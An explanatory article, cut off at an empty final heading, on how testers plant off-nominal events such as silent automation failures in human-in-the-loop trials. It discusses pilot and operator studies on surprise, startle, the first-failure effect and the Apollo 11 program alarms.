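# Off-nominal event injection in human-in-the-loop trials of military automation

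## Off-nominal events and why testers plant them

Off-nominal event injection is a way of testing automation together with the people who operate it. Testers stage a realistic mission, let it run normally, and then cause a problem without warning the participants. For instance, a sensor starts to give poor data, or software stops doing part of its job without raising an alarm. The testers record whether the people and the automation cope. Most of the published evidence comes from NASA and civil aviation simulators, so conclusions about military operators are often inferred from studies of airline pilots.

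Engineers use "nominal" to mean "according to plan". Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, borrowed the contrast between nominal and off-nominal from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and applied it to tests with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. An off-nominal event is any departure from plan or procedure, from a minor deviation that crews meet every week to the failure of the whole system. Software engineers use "off-nominal" a little differently. In *Off Nominal Testing*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, it describes the behaviour of the system itself, and even harmless behaviour counts if the requirements don't cover it.

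In a hypothetical trial, a ground crew operates a reconnaissance drone while software marks vehicles in the drone's video. If the trial is nominal, the drone flies its route, the software marks the trucks, an operator confirms them, and the drone returns. A dropped data link would be an off-nominal event, and it would be a planted event if the testers cut the link on purpose, usually without telling the crew. The trial is human-in-the-loop because real operators sit at the controls, whether the aircraft is real or simulated. It tests the joint system, meaning the operators and the automation together, so a truck that the software misses and the operator spots counts as a success.

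The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the makers expect the system to perform as specified. For the vehicle-marking software, that might be daylight, clear air and a height below 3,000 metres. Brittleness is a sharp collapse in performance once conditions leave that range. Any such software gets worse in dust, but brittle software marks nine trucks in ten through light haze and hardly any when there is slightly more dust. Measuring the brittleness of a whole crew with its automation is harder and needs separate treatment.

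Testers of military automation have reason to plant four kinds of event in particular. In a silent failure, the automation stops working or works wrongly without triggering an alarm or message. For example, the software may stop marking new vehicles while the video looks normal. A degraded sensor still delivers data, but the data is worse, as when ice forms on the drone's lens. In an unexpected mode change, every part still works but the automation starts doing something different, as when the autopilot drops the planned route and begins circling. At the edge of the operating envelope, conditions have drifted to the limit of what the designers allowed for, such as dusk for software that needs daylight, though nothing has failed.

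Armed forces run such trials mainly during developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers find out whether a system meets its specifications and where it fails, while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system on realistic missions so that testers can judge whether it works for the units that will depend on it.

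### Why component tests and demonstrations miss these failures

Suppose the drone's software misses 5 trucks in 100, and operators who search the video unaided miss 10 in 100. If the two sets of misses had nothing to do with each other, the pair would miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of the trucks, or one in 200. That sum goes wrong once the operators rely on the software. Someone who has watched it work for three hours may stop searching the picture and look only at the marks. Say this operator now overlooks 60 in 100 of the trucks that the software leaves unmarked. The pair then misses 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 of the trucks, six times the estimate. The figures are invented, but the relation behind them is general:

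$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{software misses}) \times P(\text{operator misses} \mid \text{software misses})$$

A component test of the software measures the first factor. A test of operators working without the software measures neither, because people search differently when they have help. A demonstration in which the software performs perfectly cannot be used to estimate the second factor, which depends on the software going wrong. To estimate it, testers need an operator who has come to rely on the automation, and the automation must then fail. Testers plant the failure because good automation rarely fails on its own.

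Evidence from cockpits suggests that concern about the second factor is justified. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled studies of how pilots responded to off-nominal events. Pilots were worse at detecting the events when they flew with advanced displays and data links, including head-up displays and "highway-in-the-sky" displays, which draw the path to fly. The researchers attributed this to complacency and cognitive tunnelling, in which attention locks onto the display. The evidence is civil, and it concerns the effect of having the technology, whether or not the technology was what failed. It does show that equipment can help people with a planned task and still make them worse at noticing unplanned events.

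Part of the problem lies in the requirements that component testers check against. Foyle and Hooey report Leveson's complaint that software requirements typically omit what the software should *not* do, and that some industry standards forbid such negative requirements. As a result, the requirements cover nominal behaviour thoroughly but other behaviour only in part. According to NASA's software handbook, project documents also often describe off-nominal behaviour vaguely or omit it. A tester who checks only the listed requirements can therefore pass a system that behaves badly in situations they don't cover.

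Some failures also occur only within a crew. In one NASA simulation of airport taxiing, testers made the captain's head-up display show the wrong route while a map visible to both pilots showed the right one. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. A bench test of the display would have revealed the wrong route but not the friction between the pilots.

Foyle and Hooey describe three conversations with engineers who were planning human-in-the-loop tests. One engineer mainly wanted to show the benefits of a new system and feared that off-nominal scenarios would "contaminate" the nominal data. The other two conversations concerned tests of alerting systems that included too many off-nominal events. The designers didn't want to waste simulator time, so they put an alert into every run of one test and about 90 percent of the runs in the other. A participant in such a test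 soon learns to wait for the alert, so the data show how people respond to an alarm they expect, which is the easy case. This evidence is anecdotal, and Foyle and Hooey grant that each side had a point, since nominal data do need protection and much of the interesting behaviour appears in off-nominal runs. With their scenario method, they try to get both kinds of data from one trial.

### Fault injection, training and war games

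Planting events to evaluate a joint system resembles several other practices of testers and armed forces. The closest in name is fault injection into software, which doesn't require an operator. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes one form, "failure path testing", in which testers deliberately provoke sequences of events or operations that could lead to an error or an undesired result. They feed in invalid or random data, break network and database connections, restrict the program's memory, or make two processes compete for the same resource. Then they check whether the software reports the error, logs it, recovers or falls back, and loses its functions gradually instead of all at once. The department advises testers to automate these tests where they can and to repeat them after each change to the code.

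Testers can run the same fault on a program ten thousand times overnight without the program adapting to it, but an operator who has met a fault once will look for it the next time. Failure path testing also measures different things from human-in-the-loop trials. Its inputs include incorrect user actions, and its benefits include understandable error messages. But a clear message is not evidence that a busy operator will read it in time, and a silent failure produces no message.

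The Department of Defense guidebook excludes automated tasks in human-operated systems and decision aids that do not physically act, though these account for a good deal of everyday reliance on automation. It does cover human-autonomy teaming at some length, and it describes a test interface through which testers can inject disturbances while recording the operators' workload. It also notes that such injections may not capture the complexity of real environments. It is probably sensible to use the two methods in sequence. Failure path testing finds many faults with little effort, and testers can then put the few that matter most in front of a crew.

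Training exercises also use scripted problems, often on the same simulator and with the same fault menu, but their purpose is to improve the trainees. An instructor may therefore give hints, stop the run to explain, and repeat the problem until the trainees get it right. An evaluator wants to learn how the joint system behaves as it stands, and any hint spoils the measurement. If four crews out of ten overlook a frozen display, an instructor would coach those crews, whereas an evaluator would report a finding about the display.

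In a war game, the trouble comes from an opponent who is trying to win. Participants expect hostile action, even if they do not know its form, and a good opponent adapts to what they do, so no two games present quite the same problem. Testers who plant an event fix its content and timing beforehand so that they can compare crews. Jamming is a planted event if the test plan degrades the drone's navigation signal at minute 40 for every crew, but it is enemy action if an opposing team decides whether and when to jam. In the second case, a crew's poor result may only mean that it faced a cleverer opponent.

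### The planted alarm before Apollo 11

The best-known planted event comes from a civil spaceflight training run that in effect served as an evaluation. Gene Kranz, the flight director for the first Moon landing, described it in an interview that NASA recorded in January 1999. In the last weeks before launch, his controllers in Houston repeatedly rehearsed the descent with problems devised by a simulation supervisor, Richard Koos. The final runs were normally meant to build confidence, but Koos used one to plant computer program alarms that the controllers had neither seen nor studied. The guidance officer, Steve Bales, decided from the alarms that they had to abort the landing.

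In the debriefing, the controllers thought they had done everything right. Koos told them they should not have aborted. He said they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and considered an abort only if they found something else wrong. Kranz was furious, but ordered Bales to work out rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales called late that night to say Koos was right.

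Peter Adler, one of the programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the lander's flight software, explains in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that the reason lies in how the lander's computer managed its memory. Each job the computer scheduled took one of seven small blocks of working memory, and bigger jobs also needed one of five larger areas. Alarm 1202 meant that no small block was free, and alarm 1201 meant that no larger area was. In either case the computer restarted itself and resumed the essential jobs, such as steering the engine, near the point where they had stopped. The programmers had tested this restart extensively and it worked, but the joint system of people and computer still abandoned a landing unnecessarily because the people did not know what the alarm meant.

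The surviving accounts agree on the main events but differ on details such as the date. The historian Matthew Hersch, in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, dates the run to 5 July 1969, eleven days before launch, identifies the alarm as a 1201, and adds that Koos put the team through four more hours of alarm training the next day. Kranz was unsure whether the run was the last exercise or the one before. Jack Garman, a young computer specialist who had helped the trainers invent such errors, remembered it as "a few months" before the flight, as quoted in *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*. The guidance section of NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969), in a revision dated 3 July, lists nine grounds for ending the powered descent but does not include a program alarm, which fits the story of a gap in the rules.

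On 20 July both alarms went off during the real descent. Garman had a handwritten list of alarm codes by then, and according to Hersch he, Bales and the astronaut who relayed messages to the crew all recognised the alarms at once. The controllers checked guidance and navigation, as Koos had told them to, saw no fault and let the landing continue.

This is evidence from one team and one event, and nobody can say what Bales would have decided on 20 July without the rehearsal. The rehearsal also benefited only part of the joint system, because Scott and Irwin had flown the simulated landing, not Armstrong and Aldrin. According to NASA's account of Garman's career, the alarm surprised the Apollo 11 crew, who had never seen it in training. Koos did not foresee the fault itself either. By Adler's account, radar switches in the wrong configuration had flooded the computer with needless jobs. The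 trainers had planted the symptom in the simulation, and the controllers were ready for it during the landing even though no one had rehearsed its cause.

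## Surprise and the first-failure effect

When the program alarms went off during the real landing, nobody in Houston expected one at that moment, but the controllers had learned from Koos's rehearsal that such alarms could occur. Researchers describe this change in terms of expectancy, which is how likely a person thinks a certain kind of event is at a given moment. The lower the expectancy, the greater the surprise, so surprise depends on the participant as much as on the event. A dropped data link may astonish a new drone crew but only annoy a crew that loses the link every afternoon.

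Expectancy can be low for two reasons, and a simple product separates them:

$$\text{expectancy now} = P(\text{such an event in this run}) \times P(\text{it comes now} \mid \text{it comes in this run})$$

An event is unexpected in kind when the first factor is close to zero, because the participant has never considered that it could happen. It is unexpected only in timing when the first factor is high and the second is low. Suppose a drone's operators lose the link about once in every six-hour shift. They are nearly sure it will drop today, but the chance that it drops in any given minute is about 1 in 360. When the picture freezes, they know what has happened and have a procedure for it. If the vehicle-marking software instead stops marking without an alert, and the operator believes it cannot do that, the expectancy at that minute may be only slightly lower than for the lost link, but the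 operator must first notice that something is wrong.

### Surprise and startle

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, explain surprise using frames. A frame is knowledge from past experience about how a situation develops, what to look at and what to do next. Surprise arises when an observation does not fit the current frame. Sometimes a pilot can keep the frame and add a detail to it. If the observation contradicts the frame, the pilot has to find another one, which takes effort and goes badly under stress, and people tend to put it off. The researchers also assume that a mismatch must pass a threshold to be noticed, so a pilot may miss an event when the mismatch is faint and the frame makes the event unlikely. Low expectancy can therefore make people respond late or wrongly, or miss the event and feel no surprise.

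Startle is a fast, partly reflexive reaction to something sudden and intense that seems threatening, such as a loud bang. It makes people flinch and raises their stress. Thunder can startle a pilot even when the storm was forecast and so comes as no surprise, while a slow loss of airspeed can surprise a pilot without causing startle. Surprise is usually more relevant to testers of automation, because automation can fail silently.

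Surprise also seems to be more common than startle in civil flying. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle from 1994 to 2013 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential incident database. Because filing was voluntary, the counts show little about absolute rates, but reporting habits alone probably don't explain a ratio of nearly seven to one.

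Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) separated startle from surprise in a simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights in a light twin-engined aircraft, six of them with a planted event, and afterwards rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. A lightning strike, on a night when the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, was the most startling of the six events (3.3) and the least surprising (3.4). When the main flight display went black, pilots reported little startle (2.1) but considerable surprise (3.9).

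During the flights, the pilots also listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks meant that the event was occupying their minds. Each extra point of startle was associated with clicks about 49 milliseconds slower, while surprise had no separate association with speed. Chen and colleagues mention two laboratory studies from 2025 with conflicting results on startle. Duchevet and colleagues also found that startle briefly disrupted thinking, but Schwartz and colleagues found no impairment, and even a slight improvement when the mental load was high.

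Surprise may still be harmful. The digit task measured spare mental capacity and could not show whether a pilot would have overlooked a less noticeable failure. Chen and colleagues suspect that their events were too easy to understand to require much rethinking.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots repeatedly practise the same few emergencies, and they usually know which one is coming. In 2013, Steve Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how well this practice prepares pilots for emergencies that come without warning. The news article *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that 18 Boeing 747 pilots each faced standard training emergencies, including an aerodynamic stall and wind shear, both as they appear in training and in a less predictable form, closer to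 how they might occur on a real flight. The pilots' responses were correct and similar when the events appeared as in training, but slower, less appropriate and widely varied when they did not.

The pilots plainly knew the procedures, but training had given them little practice at recognising, without a cue, which one the situation called for. The study is limited as evidence about surprise because changing the form of an emergency changes what the pilot sees as well as what the pilot expects, and some of the unfamiliar versions may have been harder to interpret. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, add that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots felt surprised.

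Their own experiment deals with both problems. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator and then faced the same stall twice. Once, the experimenters announced that a stall would come at a landmark. The other time, they told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the experiment, on illusions of orientation, had begun. Five seconds before the landmark, they drew the pilot's eyes away from the displays by asking for a rating on a motion-sickness scale beside the throttles, and triggered the stall. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 for the announced stall and 8.4 for the unannounced one. Startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3.

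Pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to make their first control input when the stall surprised them, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it. The recovery procedure requires them to push the nose down before trying strongly to level the wings. Sixteen of the 20 did so when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. On the four criteria the researchers scored, no pilot did better when surprised. The researchers acknowledge that the distraction with the sickness scale must account for part of the delay, though it explains the wrong order of actions less well. Every pilot still recovered without coming near a critical safety limit.

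Half of the pilots met the announced stall before the surprise stall and half met it after. The two groups did not differ significantly, though with ten pilots in each, only a large difference would have been detectable. Pilots who had just recovered from an identical stall still reacted late to the surprise stall when they believed the experiment had moved on. Evidently, misdirection can make an event unexpected even when it is not the first of its kind.

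Other civil studies also suggest that surprise impairs pilots' performance. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, reviews an experiment in which Schroeder and colleagues led pilots to expect a different event, then caused a stall on final approach. Although the pilots had performed the recovery many times, 78 percent made errors in it. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have erred without the surprise. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes a study that compared announced and unannounced events. In it, 22 private pilots faced two stalls and two engine failures, with one of each announced in the briefing. The unannounced events disrupted their instrument scans.

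### The pooled miss rates

The pilots in the stall experiments could hardly fail to notice that something was wrong. Many events that matter in tests of automation are easier to overlook, and the basic measure for those is the miss rate, the share of planted events that participants fail to notice. Reliable miss rates for true surprises are scarce. In *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise*, Wickens (2001) complained that psychologists mostly analyse typical behaviour, although accidents often begin with atypical events. Hooey and colleagues also point out that a simulator study can often collect only one true surprise from each participant.

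In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 studies from 18 publications, all of which used reasonably realistic aircraft simulators. The planted events included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path, a warning light and a severe-weather alert. For each comparison, the researchers divided the total number of events pilots missed by the total number they encountered, so larger studies counted for more. In an example from Hooey and colleagues, one miss in 5 events and 30 misses in 50 combine to 31 in 55, or 56 percent, whereas a plain average of the two rates would be 40 percent.

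Overall, pilots missed 32 percent of the events, although a pilot who was looking for them could have seen them all. The researchers then separated the first, or only, off-nominal event that each pilot encountered from all later ones, including later events of a different type.

| Where the event appeared | First failures missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
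| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Both places together | 48% | 29% |

Pilots missed first failures outside the window about twice as often as later ones, but the researchers were surprised to find no such difference for failures inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring expectations from real flying. Instrument faults are fairly common in service and obstructed runways are rare, so the first warning light in a simulator is less surprising than the first aircraft on the runway. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the result. Wickens and colleagues instead suspect that other differences between the studies cancelled out the effect inside the cockpit.

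The main weakness of the analysis is that it mostly compares pilots from different studies, which also used different equipment. The researchers acknowledge one confound, a highway-in-the-sky display that holds the pilot's gaze inside the cockpit. It was in use during many of the first failures outside the window but fewer of the later events. Pilots missed 55 percent of first failures outside the window with the display and 33 percent without it. If all these figures come from the same events, about three-quarters of the first failures outside the window must have involved the display.

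A rough correction is to compare the 33 percent without the display with the 23 percent for later events, which reduces the gap from 27 percentage points to 10. Some later events may also have involved the display, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that more than half of the 27-point gap, the best-known first-failure figure, could come from the equipment.

The head-up display results are similarly hard to interpret. Pilots missed 40 percent of later events with a head-up display and 28 percent without one, as earlier research would predict. For first failures, they missed fewer with the display than without it (37 against 48 percent), though this difference was not statistically significant. The likely reason is again the highway display, which appeared only in the group without a head-up display.

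The miss rates by event location depend on which studies are included. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same year as the journal article, reports that pilots missed 55 percent of events outside the window and 19 percent of those inside. The journal article reports the reverse order, with 29 percent missed outside and 39 percent inside. In both papers, pilots missed 50 percent of first events outside the window and 23 percent of later ones, so at least that contrast did not depend on the choice of studies.

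Hooey and colleagues also concede that they used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, 10 percent, and had no data from real operations. They had meant to include accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant ones the crew had eventually noticed the problem, very quickly if it affected how the aircraft handled. Many of the pilots flew alone, and the researchers presume that a second crew member would lower the miss rate. The analysis also seems to treat several later events met by the same pilot as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. None of the events required a pilot to piece together several clues, as an operator must when automation goes subtly wrong. The 32 percent is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate of a drone crew, or of any military crew.

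### When the automation fails for the first time

A hazard such as an aircraft on the runway can occur without any automation failure. When an aid fails after working perfectly, the operator may also be less prepared, because the aid's good record gave them a reason to stop checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored early research on this effect. In 1989 two of its researchers, Thackray and Touchstone, had people watch a simulated air traffic control display for two hours. Some had a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People with the aid responded more slowly than people without it at the first failure, but not at the second. The researchers had expected people to neglect the task more as the session went on, but did not find this.

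One possible reason is that the early failure put people on their guard. To avoid this, a tester can let the automation fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) did so in a 30-minute flight simulation, reported in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. One group kept the aircraft on track, managed the fuel and monitored the automated engine control at the same time. They detected the single automation failure less well than participants detected engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them detected it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

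The late decline may not be due to trust built up over 20 minutes of reliable automation, because a group with a simple visual monitoring task and no automation to trust declined in the same way. Tiredness or boredom could explain the decline in the simple task. In the complex task, the decline seems to require competition from other duties, since participants who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. The experiment is good evidence that people monitor automation poorly even for a single failure, but weaker evidence that flawless automation makes their monitoring worse over time.

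Automation that fails once in half an hour is still far less reliable than automation that is almost always right. In an earlier supervisory control experiment, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*) had 96 participants monitor displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. Even at 95 percent, the chance of at least one error in 14 decisions is $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$, so few participants would have kept believing that the system never fails.

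In *Near-Perfect Automation*, a US Naval Research Laboratory study, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 participants to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's only mistakes were one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants noticed the missed target, while 67 percent noticed the false alarm. Unlike a false alarm, which puts something on the screen that a person can check and reject, a missed target leaves the screen looking normal.

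This experiment comes close to measuring how often operators overlook targets that the software has missed. In it, 66% of participants overlooked the target, while the hypothetical drone operator overlooked 60% of the trucks the software missed. However, it was a laboratory task in which each participant had only one chance to notice the target and nothing at stake.

A related military case is target cueing, in which a display points to where a target should be but occasionally points to the wrong place. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh studied unreliable cues for the US Army around 2000, and later writers on the first-failure effect often cite their work. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, returned to the problem with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay cues on the wearer's view. The most helpful kinds of cue were also the ones people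 followed most blindly when they were wrong. Because the cues erred repeatedly, the study is more about misplaced reliance in general than about first failures. It does show that people can keep following a cue after they have had the chance to learn that it errs.

### Expectancy, monitoring and trust

Researchers offer three main causes for poor performance at a first failure: the operator thinks a failure unlikely, looks less often at the place where it would show, and trusts the automation because it has always been right. These causes reinforce one another, because an operator who has stopped searching the picture will not see the software miss a truck and so will keep trusting it. Up to a point, checking less is sensible, because checking a reliable aid takes attention from other work.

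Of the three causes, low expectancy has the best evidence, because Landman and colleagues changed what the pilots expected and kept the stall the same. The evidence for reduced monitoring comes from eye movements in the Naval Research Laboratory study, where participants who detected the failures had looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often. This is a correlation, and attentive people may simply be better at the task. Trust is the hardest to isolate, because failure-free operation builds trust and also lowers expectancy.

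How a failure affects trust depends on whether the operator notices it. In the near-perfect study, participants who detected a failure trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed it trusted the automation more because it seemed to them to be still working well. Trust that has fallen usually recovers with time. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant and found that trust dropped when a pump developed a fault, then recovered gradually over later runs. An operator whose trust has recovered may be nearly as unready for the next failure as for the first.

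This complicates any comparison of first and later failures. A participant who overlooked the first failure, and whom nobody has told about it, meets the second in the same state of mind. Suppose that 66 of 100 operators miss the first failure, and that at the second the unaware operators again miss 66 percent while the 34 aware ones miss only 20 percent. The miss rate at the second failure is then

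$$0.66 \times 0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.20 \approx 0.50$$

The group improved by 16 percentage points, although becoming aware produces an improvement of 46 points. These figures are invented, but any trial that compares events only by their order will understate the effect of awareness. Sorting participants by whether they noticed the first failure overstates it, since those who noticed were probably better observers to begin with.

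### More automation and worse failures

How much work the automation takes over also matters. Onnasch and colleagues reviewed 18 experiments in 2014 and ranked the systems by their degree of automation. At the low end a system gathers or highlights information, further up it recommends a decision, and at the top it acts. For the drone, these stages would be marking vehicles, suggesting which one to follow, and steering the camera after it. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but when it failed they performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

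The explanation fits the rest of the evidence. An operator who chooses which vehicle to follow has to keep track of the scene. When the camera selects the vehicle automatically, the operator can stop keeping track, and then has only seconds to catch up if the selection is wrong. However, the review counted which experiments found significant differences, which gives little indication of how large those differences were, and many of the experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Experts who know their plant well may be less vulnerable than students with an hour's practice. Military operators could resemble either group, depending on how long they have had the system.

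### Where the effect disappears

The first-failure effect does not appear in every data set. The pooled pilots missed the same share of cockpit events whether the events came first or later. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the order in which pilots flew the eight scenarios had no significant effect on their reaction times. Those pilots had heard definitions of startle and surprise in the briefing, so they must have suspected that something would go wrong. They still rated the planted events between 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5 for surprise, compared with less than 2 for the normal take-off and landing. Evidently, pilots who know that a trial contains surprises can still be surprised by a particular event.

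These exceptions involve events that are either hard to miss or already familiar. People notice an event that they feel through the controls or that sets off a loud alarm whether it comes first or fifth, so surprise can affect only the quality of their response. They also partly expect events of a kind they already meet in service, even the first time one appears in a trial. The first-failure effect should therefore be strongest for events that are both easy to overlook and new in kind. The silent failure of a trusted aid fits that description better than anything in the pooled civil data, but the prediction that the effect is strongest for such failures has not yet been well tested.

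It is still unsettled whether a first failure differs from later ones in kind or only in degree. Wickens and colleagues fitted a model of attention to their miss rates, giving a first failure an expectancy of zero and later failures a slightly higher one. The model predicted a smaller gap between miss rates for first and later failures than the data showed. They suggest that the highway displays may have inflated the observed gap, or that a first failure may be a different kind of experience. They add that people may not treat very small probabilities proportionally, so that the step from "never" to "hardly ever" feels larger than it is. If so, a difference in degree would look like a difference in kind.

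Some arithmetic favours a difference in kind. Consider an operator who judges the software purely by its record. A standard rule for estimating a chance from $n$ past cases with $f$ failures is

$$P(\text{next case fails}) = \frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an operator who has seen 200 flawless cases would put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in 202, or 0.5 percent. If it does fail, the estimate rises to 2 in 203, or 1 percent, which gives the operator little reason to watch much more closely. So if a single failure does sharpen people's attention considerably, they must have learned more from it than the change in this estimate. They may have learned that the system can fail in this way, which Landman and colleagues would call a new frame. Or they may have learned that the testers plant failures and will probably plant another.

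The pooled figures cannot show whether the first failure differs from later ones in kind or only in degree, because they combine all events after the first. A better experiment would present the same silent failure to separate groups that had already noticed zero, one, two or four failures. If the difference is only one of degree, the miss rate should fall smoothly as the number of earlier failures rises, whereas a difference in kind should produce most of the drop between the groups with zero and one. Adding a group that had only been told about a failure in the briefing would show whether this has the same effect as experiencing one.

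## Silent automation failures

When automation fails silently, the operator can detect the failure only from the system's behaviour, which depends on how the automation fails. In a passive failure, a drone's autopilot stops acting, but the drone flies on as before, so the operator may see nothing wrong until a gust pushes it off course. In a slow drift, the autopilot tilts the drone by perhaps a quarter of a degree each second. In a hard-over, it drives the controls as far as they will go in the wrong direction. This is difficult to overlook but leaves the least time to act, because the drone may be on its side within seconds.

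### Why quiet failures are hard to notice

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), a civil study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared how often pilots missed passive autopilot failures and slow drifts. Eighteen experienced pilots, mostly from airlines, each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. On many approaches, the autopilot failed in pitch or roll below 450 feet. The pilots failed to notice 39 of 216 passive failures within 30 seconds, compared with 5 of 216 slow drifts.

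Only a third of those failures were silent. For the others, the pilots also had a caution light, either alone or with a panel naming the failed axis.

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Slow drifts missed | Mean response, passive | Mean response, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 15.68 s | 7.15 s |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 14.34 s | 6.82 s |
| Light and panel | 2 of 72 | 1 of 72 | 8.43 s | 7.18 s |

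Pilots missed 29 percent of silent passive failures and 3 percent of silent drifts. The aircraft sank an average of 146 feet before they responded to a silent passive failure and 68 feet before they responded to a silent drift. A caution light alone helped little because it did not show what had failed. False alarms and wrong identifications rose slightly with the light, and Vreuls and colleagues suspected that pilots had begun to guess.

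Every pilot flew the runs without warnings first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in the later runs. Practice cannot easily explain the gap between 16 misses and 2, because the order of those two conditions alternated between pilots. Vreuls and colleagues say the pilots must have realised very early that failures were coming, so 29 percent is probably too low for pilots who expect a normal flight.

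A simple model shows why a passive failure is so hard to catch. If a pilot notices a deviation once it reaches a size $\theta$, and the deviation grows at a steady rate $r$, the time to notice it is

$$t = \theta / r$$

With a threshold of 5 degrees, a drift of 0.2 degrees per second takes 25 seconds to become noticeable, while a roll of 15 degrees per second takes a third of a second. After a passive failure in still air, the rate of deviation $r$ is zero, so the pilot could wait indefinitely for a noticeable change.

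Real response times match the model only roughly. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, reported two FAA studies in a light-aircraft simulator, with 29 pilots in one and 24 in the other. They told the pilots the studies were about routine autopilot use, then planted four malfunctions in each flight, 13 to 15 minutes apart.

| Malfunction | Speed | Time measured until | Mean | Range |
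|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll motor ran to its stop | 12–15°/s | first response | 3.2 s | 1.1–4.9 s |
| Autopilot rolled past its target | 6°/s | autopilot disconnected | 16.5 s | 1.8–107.1 s |
| Nose drifted down | 0.2°/s | first response | 16.6 s | 0.3–73.7 s |
| Attitude indicator drifted | slow | first diagnosis | 48.8 s | 12.7–263 s |

The runaway roll motor moved the aircraft at least 60 times as fast as the pitch drift did, but pilots responded only about five times as fast. People need a few seconds to look, understand and act, however fast the aircraft is moving. A slower failure can also end in a steeper bank. The steepest bank averaged 48 degrees when the autopilot followed a drifting attitude indicator, compared with 38 degrees after the roll motor ran away.

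Some of these times do not measure how quickly pilots noticed the failure. In the 6-degree-per-second failure, pilots who disconnected the autopilot without trying anything else took 5.9 seconds on average, but those who overpowered it by hand took 26.3 seconds. Some pilots deliberately kept a malfunctioning autopilot engaged while they diagnosed it. The 0.3-second response in the pitch drift came when the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree, so the pilot was probably acting for another reason.

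In *An Investigation of the Ability to Recover from Transients Following Failures*, Mansur and Schroeder (1988) tested five US Army helicopter pilots in a large moving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot flew a combat mission alone, with orders to report enemy positions and type in damage assessments. The researchers injected hard-over failures of various strengths, with no warning device. They had told the pilots that a failure could come at any time, but the mission left the pilots little attention to spare. Pilots noticed some of the milder failures very late or not at all. One pilot did not know that the vertical control had failed until told afterwards.

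Mansur and Schroeder also describe how this problem affected military specifications. An earlier US requirement for aeroplanes had asked that motions after a failure be "small and gradual enough" to avoid danger. The next revision dropped the phrase because a noticeable jolt may alert the pilot. General Dynamics had suggested a minimum jolt after its experience with the B-58 bomber, but the specification never set one.

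Automation that works properly can also hide a failure elsewhere. Van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, describes China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot steered against the resulting turn while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Beringer and Harris created a similar hazard by making the trim motor push the nose down while the autopilot held it up, until the autopilot could no longer do so. Thirteen of the 24 runs ended in excessive speed or a steep descent close to the ground. A warning light came on, so this failure was not silent. Half the pilots were also meant to get a tone, but it made no visible difference.

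### Flying by hand or watching

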